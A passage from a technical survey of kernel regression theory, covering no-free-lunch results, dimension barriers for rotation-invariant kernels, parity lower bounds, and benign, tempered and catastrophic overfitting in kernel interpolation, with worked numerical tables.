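The sample contains no information about the labels of the missing points, so any rule's error from these points, averaged over all labellings, is Uₙ/2. The error is at most Uₙ for any one labelling, so at least a third of the labellings give an error of Uₙ/4 or more. Since this holds for every n, some labelling gives such an error for infinitely many n.

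The remaining step is to choose the probabilities so that Uₙ/4 stays above aₙ. This is always possible because a small share of the probability can be spread over a very large number of points. If 1 per cent of the probability is spread over a billion equally likely points, a million examples include only about 10,000 of them, so the sample misses almost all of that 1 per cent.

The theorem is compatible with universal consistency because a consistency theorem fixes the distribution and then lets n grow, whereas Devroye fixes a rate and then finds a distribution on which the rule converges more slowly. For any fixed probabilities, Uₙ goes to zero, since every point eventually appears in the sample. A support vector machine that meets Steinwart's conditions converges on all of these distributions, but no single rate holds for all of them.

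Steinwart and Scovel (2004), in *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, conclude that a guarantee for a given sample size needs an assumption about the distribution. They doubt the usual assumptions, because real problems almost always have some label noise and label probabilities are often not smooth. They instead assume that few inputs are almost equally likely to have either label, and that few clearly labelled inputs lie close to the class boundary. Under strong versions of both assumptions, the excess error of a support vector machine falls almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the sample size, if it uses a Gaussian kernel whose length-scale changes suitably with n. They add that one cannot say in general whether real problems meet such conditions.

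### Averaging over every possible target

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem averages over targets instead of using a single bad distribution. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) states that every learning algorithm has an error rate of 1/2 on inputs outside the training sample, when averaged uniformly over all possible two-label targets. At each of these inputs, half of the targets consistent with the data have one label and half have the other.

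*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a Bayesian version, in which a statistician tries to avoid any bias by starting with a uniform prior over all functions. Under this prior the values at different inputs are independent, so no observation changes the prediction anywhere else. The corresponding GP has a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs coincide and 0 otherwise, and its posterior mean is zero at every new input. A Gaussian kernel is universal, but it makes practically the same predictions when its length-scale is far shorter than the gaps between inputs.

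A kernel model therefore predicts well only if its kernel suits the target. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers two explanations of why a preference for simple functions might work. One is that the world is simple, and the other is that data sets are simple because people decide what to measure and how to classify it. Both leave open what counts as simple, since measures of simplicity such as the RKHS norm depend on the kernel.

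The theorem is also much weaker when the data are unevenly distributed. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) bounds the gap between training and test error using the Rényi entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The amount of training data that suffices for this bound is roughly the exponential of the entropy. For example, thirty yes-or-no inputs have about a billion possible combinations, but if only 1,000 of them occur, equally often and each with a fixed label, the exponential is 1,000.

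### Sample sizes in many dimensions

Smoothness rules out the arbitrary labellings in Devroye's proof, but it helps less as the number of inputs d grows. Setting the minimax rate from the previous section equal to a desired root-mean-square error ε, with constants dropped, gives

n = (1/ε)^(2 + d/β)

For an error of 0.1, the sample sizes are:

| Inputs d | Smoothness β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
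| 1 | 10³ | 320 | 160 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 10⁵² | 10²² |

The 10¹² measurements in the previous section's cell calculation come from 10¹⁰ cells of width 0.1 with about 100 measurements in each. Halving the error multiplies the required sample by 2¹², or 4,096. With 100 inputs and a million examples, the target would need about 25 derivatives for the error to reach 0.1.

The dropped constants depend on d and on how much the target varies, so these figures show how the requirement grows, not how much data a particular problem needs. The growth is still so steep that the classical rates are uninformative for many modern problems. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) note that machine learning problems often have at least 100 input variables and between 10⁴ and 10⁸ examples, so a sample size that grows exponentially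 with d is unrealistic. They ask what a kernel can learn when n grows only as a power of d.

### Why high-dimensional kernels learn low-degree polynomials

A kernel is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to both inputs leaves its value unchanged. Gaussian and Matérn kernels with a single length-scale have this property, as do kernels that depend only on the dot product.

Ghorbani and colleagues studied these kernels with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They took n well between dᵖ and dᵖ⁺¹ for some whole number p, and split the target into its best approximation by a polynomial of degree p and a remainder. As d grows, the average squared error of any weighted sum of the n bumps is at least about the average square of the remainder, even if the weights are chosen with full knowledge of the target. Under mild conditions on the kernel, kernel ridge regression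 with a small enough penalty achieves this error, so it learns only the degree-p part of the target.

The reason is the number of polynomials. On the sphere, the number of independent polynomials of degree p that are orthogonal to all those of lower degree is

B(d, p) = ((2p + d − 2)/p) · C(p + d − 3, p − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For fixed p, this grows like dᵖ/p!.

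The n bumps span a space of at most n dimensions. For each of the B(d, p) polynomials, scaled to have average square 1, consider the share of its average square that this space can reproduce. Because the polynomials are orthogonal, the shares add up to at most n. Neither the kernel nor the input distribution favours any direction, so every polynomial of this type has the same expected share, which is at most n/B(d, p). With d = 1,000 the limits are:

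| Degree | Independent polynomials | Largest expected share, 10,000 examples | Largest expected share, 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 500,499 | 2% | no limit |
| 3 | 167,166,000 | 0.006% | 6% |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00002% | 0.02% |

The barrier applies even to simple-looking targets such as x₁³ − 3x₁, an example from Ghorbani and colleagues that depends on only one input variable. Someone who knew which variable mattered could determine the cubic from four noise-free measurements. On the sphere of radius √d, however, this function is almost orthogonal to all polynomials of degree 2 or less. With 1,000 input variables and a million examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can therefore reproduce less than 1 per cent of the function's average square, and predicting zero everywhere does nearly as well.

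A rotation-invariant kernel can still be universal on this sphere. In that case, kernel ridge regression is consistent for fixed d and learns every degree as n grows, but each extra degree takes about d times as much data as the one before.

### How general the barrier is

Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, found a similar barrier without assuming evenly spread inputs. Their proof uses the fact that independent high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal. For two random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the dot product t is typically about 0.03 in size. A Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 equals exp(t − 1) there, so about 99 per cent of all pairs score between 0.34 and 0.40. The power series of this function is

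e⁻¹(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + …)

and its terms shrink rapidly. Once a power of t is well below 1/n, that term and all later ones have a negligible effect on the predictions. What remains is a polynomial of low degree.

The theorem covers the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖) and the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks. It allows the inputs to have different variances in different directions. The barrier then depends on the effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction.

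Donhauser and colleagues' limit on the degree is looser than the one from Ghorbani and colleagues. With a million examples and an effective dimension of 1,000, it is 4 if the inputs lie on a sphere and 8 if their lengths vary, but the polynomial count shows that even cubics cannot be learned if the inputs are evenly spread. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

Changing the length-scale does not seem to help. If it is too short, the prediction is close to zero almost everywhere. Donhauser and colleagues prove that, for the Laplace kernel and some others, the barrier remains as the length-scale goes to infinity, and conjecture that no intermediate length-scale avoids it.

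Earlier work had proved that high-dimensional kernel regression is consistent for targets whose RKHS norm stays bounded as d grows. Donhauser and colleagues show that this condition excludes some very simple targets. For a family of kernels that multiply one factor per input coordinate, the norm of f(x) = x₁ goes to infinity with d.

They also tested the practical consequence on housing data with 372 examples and 107 features, using a Laplace kernel to predict sale prices. As they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, the test error first fell and then rose. Ridge regression, whose penalty reduces the effect of label noise, had nearly the same error as exact interpolation. They conclude that noise was not the main cause of the rise and that the irrelevant features had made the target harder to learn.

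### Parity

Parity functions are even harder to learn. Each input has d coordinates, each equal to −1 or 1, and the label is the product of the coordinates in a fixed subset. A universal kernel can represent every parity function exactly, because its kernel matrix on the 2ᵈ possible inputs is invertible.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that no kernel can learn all of them from a small sample. There are 2ᵈ parity functions, one for each subset, and they are orthogonal when all inputs are equally likely. The n bumps span at most n dimensions, so the shares of the parity functions that they can reproduce add up to at most n. For the average squared error to be at most ε on every parity function, each share must be at least 1 − ε. Therefore

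n ≥ (1 − ε)·2ᵈ

For d = 30 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 966 million examples, or 90 per cent of all possible inputs. If the subset has exactly three members, the number of functions falls from 2ᵈ to C(d, 3). For d = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound is then about 150 million examples.

The bound holds however the training points are chosen, as long as they are fixed before any labels are known. A kernel method that is free to choose its points therefore still needs 966 million labels, but other methods can identify the function from 31 noise-free labels at points chosen in advance. One point has all 30 inputs equal to 1, and each of the others changes a different input to −1. The label changes exactly when the altered input belongs to the subset. Hsu notes that efficient query methods exist even when some labels are wrong.

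The proof concerns a single kernel that must work for every parity function. A kernel built for one known parity function φ, k(x, x′) = φ(x)φ(x′), learns it from one noise-free example but cannot learn anything else.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves that the parity of all d inputs is hard to learn for every rotation-invariant kernel, extending an earlier result for the Gaussian kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenfunctions are the parities of subsets of the inputs, and the eigenvalue falls as the subset gets larger. The parity of all d inputs therefore has the smallest of the 2ᵈ eigenvalues. Since the eigenvalues add up to 1, the smallest is at most 2⁻ᵈ, which is below one billionth for 30 inputs.

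These dimension counts assume that the kernel is fixed before the labels are known. If each input has its own length-scale and the length-scales are fitted to the labels, the space of available functions depends on the target and the argument no longer applies. For x₁³ − 3x₁, making the other 999 length-scales very long would reduce the problem to one dimension. This would not help with the full parity, because every input matters equally.

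### Uneven inputs and structured targets

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) models this with a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones. Kernels need much less data in this model if the target depends only on the high-variance directions.

Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, consider Gaussian inputs whose variance falls gradually, in proportion to j^(−α) in the j-th direction. They show that the required sample size depends on the effective dimension rather than the input dimension d. If α is between 0 and 1, the effective dimension grows like d^(1−α).

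In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) calculate the error more precisely and find that the benefit depends on the target. If the target varies mainly along the high-variance directions, learning its degree-p part takes about d^(p(1−α)) examples. Otherwise it still takes about dᵖ.

With 1,000 inputs and α = 1/2, the first direction has about 32 times the variance of the last. Dropping constants, a cubic function of the first direction takes about 32,000 examples. The same cubic function of the last direction takes a billion, as it would with evenly spread inputs. (These two figures rely on a conjecture about the kernel's eigenfunctions that Rizzi and colleagues support with numerical tests.)

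If α is greater than 1, the effective dimension stays bounded as d grows, and the error for well-aligned targets falls as a power of n. But uneven inputs can make learning harder when the target does not favour the high-variance directions. With a fixed ridge penalty, learning the degree-p part of such a target requires about d^(pα) samples, more than for evenly spread inputs. These theorems apply to polynomial kernels of finite degree, which are not universal.

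The inputs may also lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is much smaller than d, a common assumption described in *High-Order Gaussian Approximation of Besov Functions on Manifolds* (2026). If inputs with 100 variables lie on a three-dimensional surface and the minimax rate depends on 3 instead of 100, the number of samples required for an error of 0.1 with β = 1 falls from 10¹⁰² to 10⁵.

Takhanov (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning*, does without a smooth surface and allows the inputs to lie on irregular sets such as fractals. He measures how well n-dimensional spaces can approximate all the bumps k(·, x) centred at possible inputs. If the worst approximation error falls like n^(−1/D), then D is the effective dimension (a different quantity from the variance ratio above). For kernel ridge regression with a limit on the norm, the excess error is at most of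 order

n^(−(2 + D)/(2 + 2D))

up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The bound improves from roughly 1/√n for very large D to 1/n for D = 0. On a sphere, D is zero for a sufficiently wide Gaussian kernel, whatever the number of inputs. This does not contradict the polynomial barrier, because the norm limit can exclude good approximations to the target, and the bound applies only when n is large.

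Structure in the target can help even when the inputs fill the whole space. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) analyses priors that sum several GPs, each depending on a small group of inputs. With Matérn kernels of matching smoothness, the contraction rate depends on the size of the largest group. If a target with ten inputs contains only individual effects and pairwise interactions, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1 with β = 1 falls from 10¹² to 10⁴. Like the additive kernels described earlier, such a prior is not universal, and it learns faster because it rules out targets that a universal kernel would allow.

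### Worst cases and individual data sets

A minimax lower bound concerns the hardest problem in a class, which can differ for each sample size n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) contrast this with Devroye's theorem, where a single distribution is bad for infinitely many n.

The difference can be large. Suppose the inputs take finitely many values, each with a fixed label, and a rule memorises the examples it has seen. For any one distribution, the chance that a given value has not appeared in n examples falls exponentially with n, and so does the error. But for every n there is a distribution with 10n equally likely values. After n examples, about 90 per cent of those values are still unseen, and the average error is about 45 per cent. Antos and Lugosi make the general point that a minimax bound can hold even when the error falls exponentially on every fixed problem in the class.

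The theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues gives the error for each target separately, so the polynomial barrier is not a worst case over targets. Applying the theorem to a particular data set would require knowing how much of the target lies above degree p and whether the inputs resemble those in the theorem. A data set with 1,000 inputs and a nearly linear target can meet every condition of the theorem and still be easy to learn.

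Testing on held-out data measures generalisation more directly. If a classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of 10,000 new examples from the same distribution, its estimated error rate on that distribution is 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, however many inputs there are.

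## Fitting noisy labels exactly

Approximation power alone does not determine how well a method predicts. Kernel ridge regression with a universal kernel and a suitable penalty is consistent. Removing the penalty leaves the kernel and its RKHS unchanged, but with noisy labels and a fixed input dimension, the unpenalised fit with a Laplace kernel does not approach the lowest achievable error, however large the sample. The unpenalised fit with a modified Laplace kernel, whose RKHS contains exactly the same functions, does approach it.

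### The minimum-norm interpolant

A universal kernel is strictly positive definite, which means, as noted earlier, that its kernel matrix K is invertible for any distinct inputs. The function

f̂(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y

passes through any list of labels, including the results of coin tosses. It is the limit of the ridge prediction as the penalty λ goes to zero.

Like the ridge prediction, f̂ is a linear combination of the kernel functions centred at the training inputs. Adding a component orthogonal to these functions would increase the norm without changing the values at those inputs. So f̂ is the minimum-norm interpolant, the RKHS function of smallest norm that fits every label.

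Choosing the smallest norm matters because an exact fit alone barely constrains predictions elsewhere. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) point out in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that, for any function with a finite average square, some interpolant in the RKHS comes arbitrarily close to it in average squared error. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the minimum-norm interpolant if it starts from the zero function.

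### Early experiments with noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal fitted Gaussian and Laplace (Matérn with ν = 1/2) kernels to six real data sets, including handwritten digits and speech sounds, until the training error was almost zero. In most cases the test error stayed level or kept falling as the fit became exact, and stopping the training early helped little or not at all.

They also created two data sets with 50 inputs and a known noise level. In one, the classes overlapped so much that the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15.9 per cent. The interpolant stayed within 5 per cent of the optimum, even after they added more label noise. In the other, the classes were well separated. Randomising 1 per cent of the labels there increased the RKHS norm more than tenfold, but the classifier remained close to optimal.

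How easily a kernel fit noise did not predict its test error either. On the digits, the Laplace and Gaussian kernels had very similar test errors, although the Laplace kernel needed 7 passes through the data to fit random labels and the Gaussian kernel needed 873. To fit the real labels, they needed 4 and 20 passes respectively.

Bounds based on the RKHS norm do not easily explain these results. Belkin and colleagues proved that when n examples with d input dimensions have noisy labels, any function in a Gaussian RKHS that fits the labels with a fixed margin has a norm of at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), for positive constants A and B. Bounds that grow like a power of the norm therefore become useless as n increases. When d is 50, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.15 at a thousand examples to 1.32 at a million, so the theorem by itself may imply little growth. However, the norms they measured did rise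 quickly.

A more basic difficulty with bounding the gap between training and test error is that the gap is the whole test error when the training error is zero. Suppose random labels replace 80 per cent of the labels in a problem with ten equally common classes. Even a perfect classifier then disagrees with 72 per cent of new labels, and guessing disagrees with 90 per cent, so a useful bound would have to fall between these figures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that none of this contradicts classical learning theory, because the conditions of its theorems do not hold. The class of functions is not simple, and the algorithm does not accept a worse fit to get a simpler function.

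The experiments mostly concerned classification, where only the sign or the largest score matters, and the data had many input variables. Exact fitting works much less well in regression with few input variables.

### Why the noise remains in a fixed dimension

*Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, compares the Laplace kernel's minimum-norm interpolant in one dimension to a rope hanging from nails, one at each data point. Between two neighbouring nails, the shape depends only on their two labels.

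If the gap between neighbouring training points is short compared with the kernel's length-scale, the fitted function is almost straight between them. At a fraction t of the way across, the noise in the prediction has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap. Adding data narrows the gaps but leaves this average unchanged.

With a shorter length-scale, the fitted curve falls back towards zero between the training points. This reduces the error from noise but moves the curve away from the target. The table gives exact values for evenly spaced inputs when the target is the constant 1 and the noise variance is 1. Errors are average squared distances from the target, so predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1.

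| Gap divided by length-scale | Error from noise | Error from missing the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The sample size does not appear in the calculation. The best total is about 0.50 with a hundred points or a billion.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved a general version for any fixed odd dimension. They assume a smooth, non-zero target, noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and random inputs in a ball with a density bounded above and away from zero. With probability approaching 1, the average squared error exceeds a positive constant for all length-scales simultaneously, including any chosen after seeing the data.

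The proof has two cases, which meet where the length-scale is comparable to the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, about n^(−1/d). When the length-scale is longer than this distance, the RKHS norm limits how sharply f̂ can change. f̂ is wrong by 1 at each training input, so it is also wrong in a surrounding region with volume of order 1/n. The total volume of these n regions does not shrink as n grows. When the length-scale is much shorter, f̂ is close to zero over most of the domain and too small overall to match the target.

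*Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) reports that Buchholz extended the result in 2022 to every fixed dimension d and every kernel whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order between d/2 and 3d/4. For a Matérn kernel the order is ν + d/2, so ν must be below d/4. The Laplace kernel meets this condition only in three or more dimensions, and the Gaussian kernel never does.

In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) covered the Gaussian kernel by placing the inputs on an even grid around a circle, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. On a grid of N points, waves of frequency j, j + N, j + 2N and so on are equal at every grid point. The interpolant divides each component of the labels among these waves in proportion to the kernel's weights. If one frequency has nearly all the weight, its wave takes on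 nearly all the noise. Spreading the weight evenly over m frequencies divides the squared error from noise by m, but it also shrinks the target's wave to 1/m of its height. They proved that, for every non-zero target with a square-integrable derivative, no length-scale avoids both problems.

The failure also occurs when the fit is not perfect. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under Buchholz's conditions, a function has an excess error of at least a constant times the noise variance σ² if its training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum. Such functions include fits from gradient descent that stops too late and fits with a very small penalty. For kernels on a sphere that depend only on the dot product, the paper also proves inconsistency on average for Sobolev spaces of any higher order.

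Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, extended the result to Sobolev norms that do not come from a kernel, and calculated how the lower bound on the error depends on the norm. For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, allowing functions with twice the minimum norm divides this bound by 64. An interpolant much rougher than necessary could therefore have a small error without contradicting the theorem.

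### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An inconsistency theorem gives a lower bound on the error, so it does not distinguish a modest loss of accuracy from a complete failure. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by their expected test error as the sample grows without limit:

- Benign: the test error converges to the lowest achievable value.
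- Tempered: it converges to a higher but finite value (in classification, one that is still better than chance).
- Catastrophic: it goes to infinity, or to chance level in classification.

The definitions also apply to methods that do not interpolate. Predicting from a fixed number of nearest neighbours, for instance, is tempered.

For minimum-norm interpolation, Mallinar and colleagues link the test error to how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a) with a > 1, the test error converges to aσ². For the Laplace kernel, a is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d and the overfitting is tempered. The same calculation for a general Matérn kernel gives an excess error of 2νσ²/d, so smoother kernels do worse. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than i^(−a) for any a, and its overfitting is catastrophic.

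Benign overfitting requires eigenvalues that fall extremely slowly, such as 1/(i·(ln i)²). Mallinar and colleagues knew of no familiar kernel with this property in a fixed dimension.

Experiments fitting pure noise on spheres tested these predictions. As the sample grew, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error rose, while the error of a Gaussian kernel with a penalty of 0.1 approached zero.

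The predictions rely on an approximate formula for average test error, explained in the next section, so the exact numbers can be wrong. In one dimension the formula gives the Laplace kernel an excess error of σ², whereas the rope calculation gives 2σ²/3. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved the tempered and catastrophic outcomes, but only after replacing the eigenfunctions with independent random variables. Actual eigenfunctions, such as cos x and cos 2x, depend on the same input and are not independent. Cheng and colleagues found that the tempered result depends on the independence assumption.

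The error from noise also depends on how the inputs are arranged. In the grid model of Beaglehole and colleagues, this error cannot exceed σ², whatever the kernel, so the catastrophic behaviour of the Gaussian kernel appears only with irregularly spaced inputs.

### Shortening the Gaussian length-scale

In practice people usually shorten the length-scale as the sample grows. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, used the same approximate formula to study this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension. The result depends on how the length-scale compares with the typical spacing between inputs:

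- If the length-scale shrinks more slowly than the spacing, the test error still goes to infinity.
- If it shrinks faster, the test error stays finite, but in the limit it is no better than predicting zero everywhere.
- If the two shrink in proportion, the test error stays finite but above σ². With enough noise, it is again worse than predicting zero.

Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether the interpolant can predict more accurately than always predicting zero in the proportional case when the noise is small. Tuning the length-scale can change overfitting from catastrophic to tempered, but not to benign.

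### Adding spikes to a smooth kernel

Haas and colleagues found a way to make interpolation consistent in any fixed dimension. They add a second kernel with a small height ρ and a very short length-scale γ to a smooth universal kernel:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ·k_spike((x − x′)/γ)

When γ is far smaller than the gaps between inputs, the spike kernel is 1 for an input paired with itself and almost 0 for any other pair. The kernel matrix is therefore approximately K_smooth + ρI, the same matrix as in ridge regression with penalty ρ. Away from the training inputs, the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the interpolant closely matches the ridge prediction. At each training input, a narrow spike makes up the difference between that prediction and the label.

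In the earlier example with two data points, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gave the weights 1.306 and −0.720, and predicted 0.87 and 0.07 at inputs whose labels were 1 and 0. Interpolating with spikes of height 0.1 added to the kernel gives the same weights. The interpolant equals the ridge curve except at the two inputs, where spikes of 0.13 and −0.07 make it match the labels.

Haas and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolant is consistent if ρ goes to zero slowly enough and γ shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d), roughly the distance between the closest pair of inputs. With a thousand inputs, this distance is about a millionth of the domain's width in one dimension and a quarter of the width in ten dimensions. The theorem also requires the labels to have a finite average square and the inputs not to be too concentrated around any point. For targets in a Sobolev space,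 a suitable choice of ρ gives the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Here, as in ordinary ridge regression, universality lets the smooth part approximate the target. The spikes absorb the noise. They do not reduce the largest error, because the curve still passes through every noisy label, but they occupy so little of the domain that they barely affect the average squared error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes this distinction in terms of information. Every interpolator stores all the label noise in its sample, and the harm depends on how much of that noise its predictions express.

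If both parts are Laplace kernels, the sum has the same RKHS as a single Laplace kernel, but a different norm. The two kernels can therefore represent the same functions, but fitting the same data with each gives different ones. Haas and colleagues note that the errors of two such kernels can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. The table compares outcomes for noisy regression in a fixed dimension, using only kernels that are universal at every sample size.

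| Kernel | Result of an exact fit as the sample grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed length-scale | Catastrophic |
| Gaussian, length-scale proportional to the spacing | Tempered |
| Laplace, fixed length-scale | Tempered |
| Laplace plus suitable, ever narrower spikes | Benign |

The benign case uses a different kernel for each sample size, so it does not provide the fixed kernel that Mallinar and colleagues were looking for. It also has little practical advantage over ridge regression, whose predictions it imitates.

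### When the number of inputs grows too

When inputs have many dimensions, an ordinary kernel can behave as if it had spikes. One example is a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 applied to 10,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. As in the previous section, the kernel equals e⁻¹(1 + t + t²/2 + …), where t is the dot product of two points. For a point with itself, t is 1, and for two different points it is typically about 0.03 in size. The terms from t² onwards therefore add 0.26 to each diagonal entry of K but only about 0.0002 to a typical entry elsewhere, so the kernel acts much like a linear kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.26.

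Medvedev and colleagues give a bound for such cases, again using the approximate formula. Let L be the number of independent polynomials up to the highest degree for which that number is still below n, and let U be the number after including one more degree. Apart from a term that depends on the target, the test error is at most σ² multiplied by

1 / ((1 − L/n)(1 − n/U))

For 1,000 dimensions, the multiples are:

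| Examples n | L | U | Multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,001 | 501,500 | 1.13 |
| 400,000 | 1,001 | 501,500 | 4.95 |
| 600,000 | 501,500 | 167,667,500 | 6.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 501,500 | 167,667,500 | 1.12 |

The bound is small when n is far from both L and U, and it grows as n approaches either. More data can therefore increase the bound. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019) had already found an upper bound that rises and falls repeatedly when the dimension grows like a power of the sample size.

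If n grows like d^α and the target function has suitably low degree, the overfitting is benign when α is not a whole number and tempered when it is. Medvedev and colleagues consider dimensions that grow more slowly than any power of n. They find benign overfitting for a Gaussian kernel with a fixed length-scale when d = 2^√(log₂ n), but show that it is impossible for a broad class of dot-product kernels when d = log₂ n.

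Exact fitting can even be the best choice in high dimensions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) studies gradient training without a penalty as dimension and sample size grow in proportion. The result depends on the balance between the part of the kernel that matches the underlying rule and the higher-order parts that can memorise unpredictable labels. On one side of a critical balance, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping is necessary. On the other side, the test error falls until the fit is exact, but it ends higher than another kernel could achieve. At the critical balance, exact fitting gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the families studied can reach at any stopping time.

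All these classifications describe a limit, but a real data set has only one sample size and one dimension. With 65,536 examples, both 2^√(log₂ n) and log₂ n equal 16. A data set of that size with 16 input dimensions therefore belongs both to a sequence in which the Gaussian kernel's overfitting is benign and to one in which it is not.

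## Calculating average test error from a kernel's eigenvalues

A short set of equations predicts the average test error of kernel ridge regression at a given sample size from the penalty, the noise variance, the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's expansion in the kernel's eigenfunctions. Mallinar et al. and Medvedev et al. relied on these equations for their results on overfitting. The equations are approximate in most settings but often accurate, and they can predict very different errors for two universal kernels on the same task.

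### Eigenfunctions and the target's expansion

Let X be a random input. A function φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel k, with eigenvalue μ, if

E[k(x, X)φ(X)] = μφ(x) for every x

One can choose the eigenfunctions so that each has average square 1 and any two are orthogonal, meaning that E[φᵢ(X)φⱼ(X)] = 0. The kernel is then the sum

k(x, x′) = μ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + μ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

The eigenvalues add up to the average of k(X, X), which is 1 for Gaussian and Matérn kernels.

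The eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution as well as the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel with a long length-scale, they are close to the Legendre polynomials if the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and close to the Hermite polynomials if the inputs are normally distributed.

The target has the expansion f₀ = v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, where vᵢ = E[f₀(X)φᵢ(X)]. The squares vᵢ² add up to the target's average square, and the squared RKHS norm is the sum of vᵢ²/μᵢ. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) point out in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* that if the kernel is universal, the expansion includes the whole target. Universality has no other effect on the calculation because, as noted earlier, it does not depend on the sizes of the positive eigenvalues.

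### The equations

*Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (Sollich, 2001) derives a version of the equations for GPs. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives them for kernel regression, and Jacot and co-authors reached equivalent results using random-matrix theory. The simplest derivation is in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon and co-authors).

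With n examples and a penalty λ, the first step is to find the positive number κ that satisfies

Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) + λ/κ = n

As n grows, κ falls. On average, the fitted function contains a fraction

Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ)

of the target's i-th component. This share is 0.09 if the eigenvalue is a tenth of κ, 0.5 if it equals κ, and 0.91 if it is ten times κ. The predicted test error is

test error = F · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²), where F = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

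The sum in brackets is the squared distance between the average fitted function and the target function. The overfitting factor F accounts for the variation between fits to different samples.

The equation for κ makes the eigenfunctions' shares add up to n when there is no penalty, so each example adds one unit to be divided among them. A penalty reduces this total by λ/κ. Raising one eigenvalue increases its own eigenfunction's share and reduces the others.

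If a kernel is not universal, some components of a target may have eigenvalue zero. Their learned share is zero at every sample size, and the sum of their vᵢ² is the approximation error A defined earlier.

### Two universal kernels and one target

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a circle. The eigenfunctions of any stationary kernel are then the constant function and, for each frequency, a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue. Let kernel A have these eigenvalues:

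- 0.1 for the constant and frequencies 1 and 2 (5 eigenfunctions)
- 0.01 for frequencies 3 to 22 (40 eigenfunctions)
- 0.001 for frequencies 23 to 72 (100 eigenfunctions)
- positive values that add up to 10⁻¹² for all higher frequencies

Kernel B is the same except that the eigenvalues of frequencies 1 and 23 are swapped. Every frequency has positive weight in both kernels, so both are universal.

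With 40 examples and a penalty λ of 0.064, κ is 0.01. The shares add up to 4.5 + 20 + 9.1 = 33.6, and adding λ/κ = 6.4 gives 40, the number of examples. The two kernels have the same eigenvalues, so they have the same κ and the same overfitting factor, 1.60. Let the target be a cosine of frequency 1 with average square 1, and let the noise variance be 0.064.

| | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
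| Eigenvalue of the target's component | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share learned | 0.91 | 0.09 |
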